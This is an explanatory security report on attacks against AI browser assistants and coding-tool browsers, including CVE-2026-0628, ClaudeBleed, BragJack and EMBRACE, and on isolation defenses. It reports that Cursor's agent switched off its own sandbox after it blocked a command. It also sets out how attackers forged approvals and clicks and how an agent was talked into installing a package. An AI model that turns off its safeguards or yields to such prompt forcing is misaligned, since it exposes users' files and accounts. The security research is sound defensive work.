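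### Why a panel has more power than a page

Chrome and the browsers built on the same code give different programs different amounts of power. A web page has the least. It cannot browse the user's files and must ask before using the camera. An extension has more. With the user's permission, it can read and change web pages, which is how ad blockers work. The browser itself has the most. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls it a core rule that an extension must not command another extension or take control of the browser's own components.

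The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) cites the security company Forever Security, which divides an AI side panel into a "body" and a "brain". The body is the part inside the browser that can see the screen, open files and take actions. The brain is the language model on the vendor's servers. It sends commands to the body through a web page from the vendor, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome, and the body accepts commands only from that page.

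This arrangement gives a web page some of the browser's own powers. Extensions can normally change web pages, so the panel is safe only if the browser stops them from changing this one.

### CVE-2026-0628 in Chrome's Gemini panel

Chrome did not make that exception for its Gemini panel. The panel can load the Gemini web app from the same address as an ordinary tab, where the app is a normal website. In the panel, Chrome connects the app to functions that read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone, so that the assistant can carry out complex tasks.

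Unit 42 attacked the panel with an extension that used declarativeNetRequest, a standard Chrome feature for blocking or altering traffic between the browser and websites. Chrome deliberately lets extensions alter the Gemini app in a tab, where doing so gives an attacker no special powers. The flaw was that Chrome also let them alter the app in the panel, so the extension could insert its own JavaScript and run it with the panel's powers.

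In the demonstration, the user only had to click the Gemini button for an ordinary extension to switch on the camera and microphone without consent, access local files and folders, and take screenshots of any https site. The extension could also fill the panel with a phishing page, which is unusually convincing there because the panel is part of the browser window.

The script used the browser's functions directly, without involving the language model, so training the model to resist prompt injection would have made no difference.

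Unit 42 told Google about the flaw on 23 October 2025. Google reproduced it and fixed it in Chrome 143.0.7499.192, released in early January 2026. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave the flaw a severity score of 8.8, according to The Hacker News. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a browser that it says prevents such attacks. This commercial interest might raise doubts about the finding, but Google's reproduction of the flaw removes most of them.

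### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension, so its panel is not part of the browser. It took requests from the user but also accepted messages from Anthropic's website, claude.ai.

In April 2026, LayerX found that the extension accepted such messages from any script running on claude.ai. The extension checked the origin but not who had put the script there. Other extensions can run scripts inside a web page, so LayerX wrote a small extension that ran a script on claude.ai and sent Claude arbitrary prompts.

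Claude normally asks the user before it sends an email or opens certain services. LayerX found that its script could give this approval in the user's place by repeating "Yes, proceed" until Claude went ahead. When Claude still refused to share a file, the researchers relabeled the "Share" button "Request feedback" and told Claude to click that. They used the flaw to share a Google Drive document with an outsider and to copy private source code from GitHub. They also had Claude send a summary of the user's last five emails to a stranger and delete the sent message.

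Anthropic replied that it already knew of the problem and would remove the code that received the messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that code but added an approval step in Claude's panel, where another extension cannot click. LayerX got around this step in two ways. The step did not apply if the user had chosen "Act without asking" mode, and if the user had not, a malicious extension could open a second panel that behaved as though that mode were on.

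Anthropic then limited what a script on claude.ai could request. According to The Hacker News, which calls the April flaw ClaudeBleed, outside scripts could no longer write their own prompts and had to choose from nine fixed tasks. Three were practice exercises for new users, and three worked with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google Doc with its comments.

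The company Manifold Security found that other extensions could still start these tasks. The page on claude.ai starts one when the user clicks a particular button, and Claude's extension watches for that click. Scripts can also generate clicks, and browsers record whether each click is real or generated, but Claude's extension did not check. Another extension with access to claude.ai could therefore create the button, choose the Gmail task and generate a click on the button.

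Manifold rated this flaw 7.7 ("high") in the default mode, "Ask before acting". In that mode the forged click loads the task, but Claude reads nothing until the user clicks an approval box, which gives the user a chance to refuse a request they never made. With "Act without asking" turned on, the task runs immediately without an approval box, so Manifold raised the score to 9.6 ("critical").

The missing click cannot explain the whole increase if Manifold used the CVSS formula given for the Netcool flaws. With every other choice at its most exposed, exploitability rises from 2.835 to 3.887 when the attack no longer needs the victim to act:

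1.08 × (3.887 − 2.835) = 1.14

That is much less than the 1.9-point difference between the two scores, so Manifold must also have changed another rating. It was probably the impact rating, because a task that waits for approval may never read any mail.

Both scores may be somewhat high, because Manifold demonstrated only that a forged click starts a task. Other extensions cannot read Claude's panel, so an attacker would need a further step to steal the results. For example, the attacker could email the victim instructions for Claude to find when it reads the inbox, which would combine the forged click with ordinary prompt injection.

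Manifold also found that Claude's panel would skip all permission checks if its address contained a certain setting. Only Claude's own extension could build such an address, so attackers would have needed another flaw to exploit this. LayerX had found a way to open a privileged panel in version 1.0.70, but Anthropic may have closed that route before Manifold tested version 1.0.72.

Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said it was already tracking the forged clicks under the earlier ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix." It classed the address setting as informative, because the extension used that setting only for tasks the user had already asked it to run unattended.

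Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80. The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed this, and as of 14 July it had found no patch or advisory. Anthropic may have had a larger repair in progress, but a report should not be marked "resolved" while the code still has the flaw.

TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports the view that adding one line to check whether the click was real would fix the problem. Anthropic should have added that check, but it would not be a complete fix, because a script that can change the page could hide the task button under something the user was about to click, producing a real click. Under LayerX's more extensive proposals, each message would carry proof of which program sent it, and each approval would cover one specific action and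 work only once.

### BragJack

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security showed that the weakness in Chrome's panel had relatives in four other products. The attack, BragJack, used one extension with two common permissions, one for changing web pages and one for declarativeNetRequest. The extension inserted code into the page that each assistant obeyed and issued commands from there. The Hacker News lists the results:

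| Product | Read local files | Take screenshots | Use camera and microphone | Control the agent | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | CVE-2026-0628 |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Edge | No | No | No | Yes | CVE-2026-55945 |
| Opera Neon | No | No | No | Yes | None |
| Claude for Chrome | No | No | No | Yes | None |

Comet did worst because its agent had the broadest powers. It was the only one of the five in which the extension could also obtain the user's browsing history.

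In *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, Trent (2026) distinguishes this method, which Forever Security calls "prompt forcing", from prompt injection. The attacker writes the entire request and sends it through the user's channel to the model, so training the model to distrust web pages helps no more than it did against Lee and colleagues' forged messages. In one demonstration, an agent summarised the user's emails and sent them to the attacker.

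The Edge result contrasts with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding in early 2026 that Copilot in Edge could not click or type. Either Microsoft had since given the assistant more abilities, or Weizman tested a different feature. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 2 July in Edge 150.0.4078.48. The flaw has a score of 4.2, less than half that of the Chrome flaw.

Google and Microsoft have patched their browsers. The other three vendors paid bounties: Perplexity $7,000, Opera $900 and Anthropic $600. A bounty suggests that the vendor accepted the report but doesn't show that it fixed the product. For these three, the public evidence comes only from Forever Security. The Hacker News describes all five cases as demonstrations and reports no known real attacks.

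### Browsers inside coding tools

Many AI coding tools now include a small browser, which the agent uses to preview a web application or read documentation. Forever Security tested five of them. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in every one, a web page or a local file could do something that a normal browser forbids.

Normal browsers enforce three rules. A web page cannot run commands on the computer, a page opened from a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser can write in the address bar. The vendors had loosened restrictions in their built-in browsers so that the agent could preview projects and read tabs, and each product broke one of these rules. Forever Security named the pattern EMBRACE.

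| Tool | What an attacker could do | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Read files across the disk from one local page | Not fixed |
| Microsoft VS Code | Read files across the disk from one local page | Not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | Read files across the disk from one local page | Fixed |
| Cursor | Run a program after one key press | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address | Fixed |

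The attack on files starts with a project folder disguised as a financial report. The developer asks the assistant to set it up, and the assistant offers a link to a page in the folder. The developer clicks the link and sees nothing happen. Claude Desktop and VS Code confined such a page to its own folder, but not the background scripts that the page could start. Codex did not confine pages. On the researchers' machine, the page collected access tokens and the developer's server login keys and sent them out.

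The built-in browsers treated a local file as the developer's own. But developers constantly open projects that other people wrote, so a local file can be untrusted content too.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports because their tools ask developers whether they trust a folder before working in it. Weizman told Zorz that everybody agrees, because an assistant is unusable in an untrusted folder, and that the prompt gives "zero protection". This is slightly overstated, since a careful developer can refuse, but the vendors' argument is weaker because both tools tried to confine a page to its folder, which implies that even a trusted project was not supposed to read the whole disk. Anthropic also accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever Security's. OpenAI had not replied to a report from July.

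The attack on Cursor began with a web page that showed a harmless "Start setup" button and hid a command behind it for the agent to read. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer approved it by pressing Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, so the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, without any instruction from the page to do so. The researchers' command only opened the Calculator, but an attacker could have launched any program. In *EMBRACE Flaws in 5 AI Coding Tools Enable Code Execution*, Ahmed (2026) calls the Copilot flaw address-bar spoofing. It would mainly help an attacker build a convincing fake login page.

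Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that Forever Security's report is partly an advertisement, because the company sells monitoring for AI agents, but that its technical details are well documented.

The same company, Forever Security, has reported one real attack that used a local file. Coding agents automatically follow an instructions file if they find one in the folder they open. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes live malware that the company caught on a customer's machine and that had planted such a file in the Downloads folder. According to the company, a website can place the file there as soon as somebody visits the site. Asking developers to trust a project therefore helps little if the hostile file can arrive without a project.

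### The malicious-extension objection

The attacks on browser panels described above require a malicious extension that is already running. A sceptic may argue that a user who has installed one is already compromised, whatever the AI panel does.

For some extensions this is nearly right. An extension that the user has allowed to read and change every website can read their email and act in their accounts without an assistant's help. Weizman accepts in *ThisBash Escape* that this "is already a serious compromise". Several of LayerX's demonstrations against Claude, such as copying source code from GitHub, would have gained such an extension very little.

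But many extensions have access to only a few sites, and Chrome's permission system is meant to limit the harm they can do. An extension that runs only on claude.ai should not be able to read the user's Gmail, but it could if it controlled Claude. CyberScoop quotes the LayerX researcher, Gispan, as saying that Chrome's security model is "explicitly designed to prevent" one extension from gaining power through another. The Gemini flaw went further by giving an extension access to the camera and local files, which its own permissions did not include.

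The damage can also reach a different computer. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands. Weizman found that an extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch as if it were the user. The extension sent four prompts and clicked the "Allow" buttons automatically. Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar package, so the attacker reassured it while posing as the user, and the package then opened the Calculator. If an employee had signed in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, an extension on their home computer could have run programs on that laptop.

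Anthropic acknowledged the flaw and planned to retire Dispatch by about the end of October 2026. In a post dated 4 November, Weizman wrote that the flaw remained exploitable until then. Weizman also wrote that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack because they too let a website direct an agent on the user's machine.

The objection also implies that victims are to blame, which is often unfair. Unit 42 has seen criminals buy or hijack legitimate extensions and send a malicious update to everyone who had them. Stores often remove malicious extensions quickly, but many people may have installed them by then.

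In one earlier case, the attacker did not need an extension. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, found by the security company Koi and since patched, that let a malicious website send prompts to the assistant without a click from the user. The Chrome Web Store listed more than three million users of Claude for Chrome. If a panel accepts commands without checking the sender, one more mistake may be enough to let any website send them.

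The objection works better as an argument about priorities. Persuading people to install an extension, or buying one they already use, takes more effort than posting a comment on Reddit, so attacks through web pages threaten more people. A company that lets its staff install only approved extensions faces much less risk from the attacks on panels, although an attacker could still buy an approved extension.

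## Why designers keep making the assumption

The table compares the five cases. They come from different decades and industries, and their makers had little reason to copy one another's mistakes. Vendors rarely document who is supposed to keep a session away from hostile material, so the fourth column is inferred from how the products work.

| Case | Where the power comes from | Untrusted content that reaches it | Who had to keep the two apart | Can the receiving system tell a forged request from a real one? |
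|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netcool/OMNIbus | An operator's login | Other web pages, text typed by colleagues, possibly text from monitored devices | The operator and the customer's closed network | Yes, if the request comes from another site and the server checks; no, if a script runs in the console's own pages |
| Home routers and local AI services | A place on the private network | Any web page open on that network | The firewall, and an owner who sets a good password | Yes, with a password, a token or a check on the Host header |
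| Comet | The user's logged-in and connected accounts | Pages, comments, links, invitations | The language model | Not reliably |
| AI browsers that read across sites | The same kind of logins, plus frames and sometimes other tabs | A page or advertisement next to the private one | The same-origin policy, which the agent bypasses, and then the model | Not reliably |
| AI side panels | The browser's own functions and the assistant's access | Other extensions, local files | The browser's rules for extensions | Often, if the panel checks the sender and the browser keeps extensions out of the vendor's page |

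As the last column shows, engineers could have built a dependable check into the consoles, routers and panels. They often did once somebody reported the flaw, but nobody has an equally dependable check for an AI browser that reads a stranger's text.

### Checking the sender and checking the text

A console's server can verify where a request came from without evaluating what the request would do. The anti-forgery token and the Origin header both work this way. IBM added a similar check to Jazz for Service Management, the platform under the Netcool Web GUI. It uses the Referer header, in which the browser names the page that a request came from. An IBM support note describes a site where the check rejected genuine requests because a proxy in front of the server rewrote their addresses but not the header. An engineer could trace the failure to the proxy and fix it with one line in the proxy's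 configuration.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with the older attacks on databases. Separating commands from data worked for databases because the engine itself treats the two differently. A language model does not, so training it to tell them apart or marking text as data only adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

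David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler was also a confused deputy, but Hardy could describe a design that would have fixed it. With a model, David C argues, developers can only make confusion rarer and limit the damage, and a model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, whom Willison quotes, take a similar view, writing that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges".

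This is the main difference between consoles and AI browsers, but it is not absolute. The console's server also fails to recognise a forged request when the script is inside its own pages. And the software around a model has a record of which words the user typed and which came from a web page. The distinction is lost only when both enter the model, so a designer can still use that record to restrict what the agent does afterwards.

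### Five proposed causes

Netcool/OMNIbus is the clearest example of a tool that stayed in use after its closed setting was gone. The browser version's configuration still reflects the older designs. According to IBM's *server.init properties*, command tools require a browser plug-in to run commands on the operator's own computer, and the map editor can open inside or outside the browser. Starting a program on the operator's machine is normal for a desktop console, but when the console moved into the browser, the same feature let a web page do something browsers normally block. Administrators can turn this feature off.

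Routers fit this explanation less well, because the web changed rather than the home network. Ramzan (2007) pointed out in *JavaScript Breaks Free* that a router with a settings page contains a web server running a web application, often one open to request forgery. Manufacturers had put these applications in homes without the defences that web developers were by then learning to add.

Comet and Atlas appeared in 2025, when everybody in the industry knew that web pages could be hostile, and neither had ever been used in a closed setting. But they were built on browser technology that had made hostile pages fairly safe to open. Roesner told the University of Washington that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose a user to attack, whereas people can now visit just about any site safely. Designers may have assumed that an agent could read pages just as safely, although most of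 the protection was built to contain scripts.

A second explanation is that designers leave safety to user habits that no software enforces. Two of the researchers behind drive-by pharming told eWeek that users were their own best defence, even though they had also proposed better factory passwords. Users may also form the wrong habit. Stamm, Ramzan and Jakobsson (2007) noted that encrypting the home Wi-Fi did not protect against this attack, because the hostile page was already running on a computer inside the network.

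AI browsers come with similar advice. OpenAI tells Atlas users to stay logged out when a task doesn't need an account, to read confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that such measures work. They cite earlier research that found people did not reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent permission prompts made them less careful.

But designers' reliance on users' habits cannot explain every case. Careful browsing would not have kept a colleague's script out of the Netcool console, and users could have protected the Gemini panel only by avoiding extensions. Designers seem instead to rely on users as a fallback, after deciding not to restrict the product.

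The third explanation is that designers often choose convenience, and it fits the AI browsers best. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that all seven agents they tested received the version of a page that a site shows to a logged-in user. Only Atlas in Agent Mode required the user to switch on a logged-in state first, and the setting then stayed on. An inherited login becomes dangerous when the agent can also act or carry what it reads somewhere else. The login does not create the flaw by itself, since Firefox also received logged-in pages and was the least risky of the seven.

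Trail of Bits notes that if the agent's tools ran without the user's logins, users would have to log in again whenever the agent needed an account. Anyone who tries the product notices the extra login within minutes, but the theft it prevents may never happen, or may happen without the user finding out.

The fourth explanation is that companies ship these products before designing their security. Roesner blames competitive pressure, and Trail of Bits describes "rapid, bolt-on integration". Brave, which was building its own agent at the time, made the same complaint about "the race to build more capable AI tools".

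Stated this simply, the explanation is unfair to at least two of the companies. Perplexity paid for an audit before it launched Comet, and OpenAI says it tested Atlas extensively. But neither company had a design that stays safe when the model has been fooled. Browser makers have done this kind of design work before. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recall that when browser makers moved embedded frames into separate processes, they had to rebuild even the page-search feature so that it would not leak information between processes.

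The way the industry measured progress probably encouraged this assumption. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) compares seven agents on WebVoyager, a test of 300 tasks on 15 popular websites. The open-source agent Browser Use came first with 89.1 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's Operator with 87. The score counts finished tasks, so keeping one site's data away from another does not raise it. The paper also shows that a web page could take control of Browser Use and steal login details.

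However, IBM had owned Netcool for about fifteen years when a penetration test found nine scripting flaws in it, so haste does not explain this case.

The remaining explanation is that each component passes review when examined on its own. This fits all five cases to some degree, most obviously the side panels. Chrome already let extensions alter the Gemini app, and its developers did not withdraw that permission when the app's panel version gained access to the camera and the user's files. Unit 42 adds that security researchers often find attacks by extensions uninteresting because the victim has to install the extension first, and that this view dates from before browsers had AI assistants.

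Netcool shows the same pattern among its parts. The IBM bulletin on the stored scripting flaw also covers a flaw in Apache Struts, an outside component, that could let an attacker run commands on the server. An earlier IBM notice about request forgery in WebSphere, the application server inside the Web GUI, refers customers to the WebSphere bulletin for the details and the fix. That is a sensible way to manage a large catalogue of software, but a bulletin about WebSphere cannot describe what a forged request would do to a telephone company's network.

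In drive-by pharming, the browser and the router each worked as its maker intended. In NemoClaw, Ollama's check on the Host header was sound until another company's installer changed the setting it depended on. 1Password examined its own extension after the attack through Comet and found no vulnerability. Mudryi and colleagues write that earlier methods for analysing threats to AI likewise concentrated on one component, the model, and on attacks against it such as poisoned training data, while a browsing agent can also fail through its browser, its tools or the logins it holds.

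The companies have published little about how they reviewed these designs, so this explanation is based on where the flaws turned up. It is probably the best account of how the assumption gets into a product, but it does not explain why the assumption stays after outsiders have pointed it out. Convenience and competition better explain why it stays in the AI browsers.

### A blind spot or an accepted risk

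With all of these causes, the Omnibus flaw is a mistake, but a company can also know about the danger and accept it. OpenAI came close to saying it had done this when it launched Atlas in October 2025.

The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, published a long statement. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes most of it. Stuckey wrote that a prompt injection might do anything from biasing a shopping recommendation to stealing email or login details. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore injected instructions and had added several layers of safeguards and detection. Even so, he wrote, "prompt injection remains a frontier, unsolved security problem", and attackers would spend significant time and resources on it.

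The statement also described two user controls. In "logged out mode", the agent works without the user's accounts. In "Watch Mode", it pauses on sensitive sites if the user looks away from the tab. Willison approved of logged out mode but could not get Watch Mode to start on GitHub or a banking site.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that Agent Mode "expands the security threat surface". According to Fortune (2025), several researchers had by then shown that a few words in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent.

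OpenAI described the danger accurately and released the product anyway, so it is hard to say the company overlooked it. In the other cases, the vendors do seem to have overlooked the danger. Google reproduced the Gemini flaw and fixed it. NemoClaw's installer gave Ollama's address as "localhost" when the whole network could reach it, and nobody who had knowingly accepted that exposure would have written the message that way.

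Even OpenAI seems to have accepted the risk of injection without treating the agent's reach across sites as a problem in its own right. The company had already said publicly that it did not expect to stop every injection, yet it declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report for lack of a full injection attack. A company that expects some attacks to succeed has good reason to study what those attacks can do.

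### The case for accepting it

The strongest reason to accept the risk is that an assistant's broad access is what makes it useful. Lee and colleagues observe that agents often can't do their job without working across the boundaries that browsers put between sites. For example, an assistant that compares a calendar with an airline's website has to read both. Hurley's *With AI browsers, IT pros consider a severe strategy* quotes Anthony Oren, who runs an IT consultancy and encourages its staff to use Atlas. Oren teaches them about known risks but, for fear of falling behind, blocks an application only when security absolutely requires it.

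Victims have also been hard to find. TidBITS (2025), a publication for Apple users, argued in November that AI browsers had too few users to attract sophisticated criminals and worked too badly for anyone to exploit them reliably. Its writer was comfortable using one for occasional experiments, but not as an everyday browser.

A vendor can also respond quickly, because it sees attacks across all of its users and can update the agent for everyone. OpenAI trained a language model to attack Atlas. This attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the agent's likely actions and reasoning. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outsiders. The attacker revises the draft and tries again several times, and OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. Some attacks steered the agent through tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and OpenAI says it found kinds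 of attack that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. Willison, generally a critic, agrees that central monitoring is a real advantage and should limit how long a new attack works.

Pawel Kurzelewski, head of security at Opera, told Hurley that there should be "no inherent difference" between securing an AI browser and an ordinary one. Kurzelewski argued that if an IT department's controls stop a human user, they will also stop an agent. This is true, but the attacks on Comet were a different problem, because the agent acted for somebody else while doing things the user was entitled to do, such as reading the user's own email. Opera's own AI browser, Neon, was later among the five products that Forever Security's extension could command.

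### The case against

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which society tolerates without having solved them. The comparison is reasonable as a forecast but weaker as a justification, because people can learn from a scam they fell for, while in an AI browser the agent is deceived, often out of the user's sight. Stuckey's stated goal was an agent that users could trust like their most competent and security-aware colleague. Willison replied that people trust a friend with a logged-in browser partly because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and an AI system does not.

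The company chooses the design and earns the revenue, while the loss falls mainly on the user and on people who never chose the product, such as anyone whose messages are in the user's inbox. Willison says that leaving security decisions to users places an "unfair burden" on almost all of them. Nielsen's *AI Browsers* describes people who adopt these browsers as taking part in "a global experiment" for the sake of their daily tasks.

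OpenAI's own example shows how little a user can do to prevent such attacks. Its automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox, telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter. In the same post, OpenAI advises users to give specific, limited instructions instead of asking an agent to review their email and do whatever is needed, but the request for an out-of-office reply was already very specific. OpenAI says its advice will not remove the risk.

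Companies can't judge the risks much better. Jason Rebholz, whose firm Evoke Security sells protection for AI agents, told Hurley that security managers have "almost no visibility" into what employees do with these browsers. They can therefore only allow the product or ban it. The risks seemed low to Rebholz at that point, but he still recommended a ban until IT teams understood them better.

The argument that AI browsers offer attackers too few victims is also weaker now. It depended on the browsers being unpopular and unreliable, and vendors are working hard to change both, so it won't hold for long if their products succeed. TidBITS may have been right at the time, but the injections that Perplexity's researchers collected from live websites suggest that attackers are already trying.

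Usefulness is still the better defence, but it does not justify every design. Wang and colleagues built a form of site separation into BrowserOS and report that the agent stayed useful and slowed only slightly. If other products can do the same, some of the risk that users now take brings them very little benefit.

Someone deciding whether to accept a risk would also want to know how large it is. OpenAI's December post explains how the company trained the attacker and why it chose that method, but doesn't give the attack success rate before or after the update.

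## Keeping logged-in sessions apart from untrusted content

Designers who don't want to accept the risk can enforce the separation that systems with the Omnibus flaw only assume, so that no browser is used for both privileged logins and untrusted content. Some companies already do this by giving their administrators a second computer.

### A separate machine for administrators

Microsoft calls the second computer a privileged access workstation, or PAW. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* describes three levels of device, of which the PAW is the only one that doesn't allow email or general web browsing. It blocks all web traffic except to a short list of permitted addresses, so an administrator can use it to open a cloud service's control panel but not a public forum.

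With a PAW, the forum page in the two-tab example would never load beside the console, so its forged request would have no session cookie to use. Blocking email also keeps out most phishing. A PAW does not stop scripts that arrive through the console itself, such as those a colleague could plant in Netcool.

An administrator who has a PAW might still log in from an ordinary laptop during an outage, so the design would again depend on the administrator's habits. Microsoft's *Use privileged access workstations* therefore tells companies to make privileged servers refuse connections from any other kind of workstation. An Australian government rule instead restricts the account, requiring organisations to keep privileged accounts off the internet, email and web services unless they have explicitly authorised an account to use online services. Microsoft suggests removing Microsoft 365 licences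 from privileged accounts so they cannot use Office 365 email. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2022) says such restrictions can prevent drive-by compromise, in which merely visiting a web page infects the machine.

Each administrator needs two computers and two accounts, and can no longer paste an error message from the console into a search engine. Microsoft admits that this is inconvenient but considers it necessary for people whose accounts could damage most of an organisation. Where this is impractical, Microsoft's *Deploy Cloud Privileged Access Workstations* suggests a virtual desktop in a data centre. This still prevents request forgery, because a hostile page in the browser on the administrator's laptop cannot use cookies on the virtual desktop. But malware that controls the laptop could operate the virtual desktop too, since, as Microsoft's device guidance points out, the security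 of a session always depends on the device where it starts.

A simpler option is to use a second browser only for the console. Browsers don't share cookies, so a page in one cannot use a login in the other. However, the administrator has to remember which browser to use, and a second browser doesn't protect a router that trusts every request from the private network.

### Shorter sessions and fresh logins

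Companies can also limit how long administrators hold extra rights. Microsoft's *Overview* of privileged access recommends granting them temporarily, after approval, instead of permanently. An engineer might get permission to change router settings for an hour. A forged request would succeed only during that hour, but a script stored in the console could remain there for weeks and run when an administrator with the right permissions opened the page. Approval also takes time, which matters most in an emergency, when the approver may be asleep. Microsoft addresses this with "break-glass" accounts, which need strict controls of their own.

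A server can instead require a fresh login before a dangerous command, such as deleting every event in the console. A page on another site cannot supply the password, so request forgery fails even during a valid session. A script inside the console is harder to stop because it could show a fake password prompt, or wait for the administrator to log in again and then send its own command.

The fresh login also fails if the browser can complete it without the user, as 1Password's extension did when it filled in the old password during Zenity's attack. A physical security key that the user must touch would have stopped the agent at that step. But a touch proves only that somebody is present, unless the key or a phone also shows which command the person is approving. Because frequent prompts make people careless, designers should reserve this step for the few commands that could do serious harm.

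### An agent without the user's logins

For AI browsers, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance, or in a minimal sandboxed one, without access to the user's cookies, history or local storage. This keeps private data from the user's accounts out of the conversation. In the Gmail thefts from Comet, the redirect would have led the agent to a login page instead of an inbox. The separation also prevents a malicious page from logging the user in to the attacker's account, or making the agent fill the user's browsing history with illegal sites, which Trail of Bits lists as another danger.

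An attacker can still put instructions into the conversation, and the agent can still open web addresses, so anything the user has typed into the chat can leak. The user's location may leak too. In one attack, Trail of Bits had an agent search for nearby restaurants and infer the user's city from the personalised results. Removing cookies makes the results less personal, but a separate browser on the user's computer normally has the same IP address, which often reveals the approximate location.

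Atlas offered this kind of separation as an option. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in logged-out mode used no existing cookies and did not log in to any account without the user's specific approval. OpenAI has since withdrawn the browser. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 August 2026 as its last day, and *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it no longer receives updates.

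Brave requires its browsing agent to use a separate browser profile, which it creates when the user turns on AI browsing. No cookies, logins, caches or other site data pass between this profile and the user's own. (The University of Washington had tested a more limited Leo feature that worked in the main profile.) Brave's agent also cannot open pages that lack https. This should keep it away from many home routers, whose settings pages often use plain http.

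Brave calls complete isolation the safest approach "for now" and warns that it does not remove the risk of prompt injection. The feature has been available in all of Brave's release channels since May 2026, but it is off by default and users have to enable it through an experimental setting.

### What current products do by default

OpenAI now offers agents both with and without the user's existing logins. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer with its own cookies and starts without any logins. When a site requires one, the user types the password into a form that hides it from the model, after a second model has checked the request for signs of phishing. The login stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website, and it asks separately before actions such as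 confirming a booking or making a payment.

OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a similar arrangement on the user's own computer. The built-in browser also keeps its own cookies, and the user can log in to sites there.

OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* guide describes the opposite design. The extension works in the user's normal Chrome profile, where the user is already logged in, so the agent can use sites such as Gmail and Salesforce. It needs the user's permission for each new site, unless the user has turned off this requirement, and always needs permission to read the browsing history. OpenAI recommends the built-in browser for public pages. But when a task needs an account, ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome, and a user who doesn't want to log in again has a reason to agree.

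Claude for Chrome also works inside the user's profile, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Anthropic blocks it from some sensitive sites, such as banks. The block keeps those sites separate without any setup by the user. However, it cannot cover every site that matters to each user, and extending it to email would remove one of the main reasons to install the extension.

The cloud browser gained support for logins in August 2026. Notebookcheck noted that, shortly before, OpenAI's documentation had said the browser would not accept credentials or sign in anywhere. OpenAI probably changed this because the browser's new example tasks include comparing plans in a utility account and updating records in accounting software, both of which require a login.

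Brave and OpenAI disagree about permission prompts. Brave decided against asking for permission on each site because, in its experience, people learn to ignore warnings when they see repeated prompts with little context. The criticism is fair, but a prompt could still have helped in Brave's own Reddit demonstration, since a user who had asked for a summary of a thread might have wondered why the agent was trying to open Gmail. But someone who had already chosen to always allow Gmail would not have seen a prompt.

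### Narrow tools and credentials for one task

Designers can also give the agent narrower tools instead of a browser. Trail of Bits suggests one tool for each service, so that a tool for Gmail cannot open the user's bank website. The agent might need dozens of such tools and would struggle with any site that lacked one.

Vardanyan (2025), whose company makes a browser agent, goes further in *Building Browser Agents* and argues against building general browsing agents at all. Vardanyan would build specialised ones and enforce their limits in ordinary code instead of leaving safety to the model's judgement. The company's agent completed about 85 per cent of 53 browser challenges, compared with about 50 per cent for earlier agents and 95.7 per cent for people. Vardanyan concludes that the models are already capable enough and that the remaining problem is architecture. But like WebVoyager, the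 test does not measure resistance to attack.

Narrow tools protect the user only if the agent has no broader tool to fall back on. OpenAI lets websites supply their own tools to ChatGPT's built-in browser, but if a site has no suitable tool, ChatGPT may use its regular browsing abilities instead. This fallback helps users finish their tasks, but it also means an attacker can ask for something the narrow tools don't cover.

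Another approach is to limit the agent's access to the credential. In October, Ofonagoro (2026) reported on 1Password for Agents in *1Password Lets AI Agents Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords*. When the agent reaches a login page, it requests access to the account, and the user approves or refuses through 1Password. The agent never sees the password. This should prevent the simplest theft in Zenity's demonstration, where the agent opened the vault and revealed an entry.

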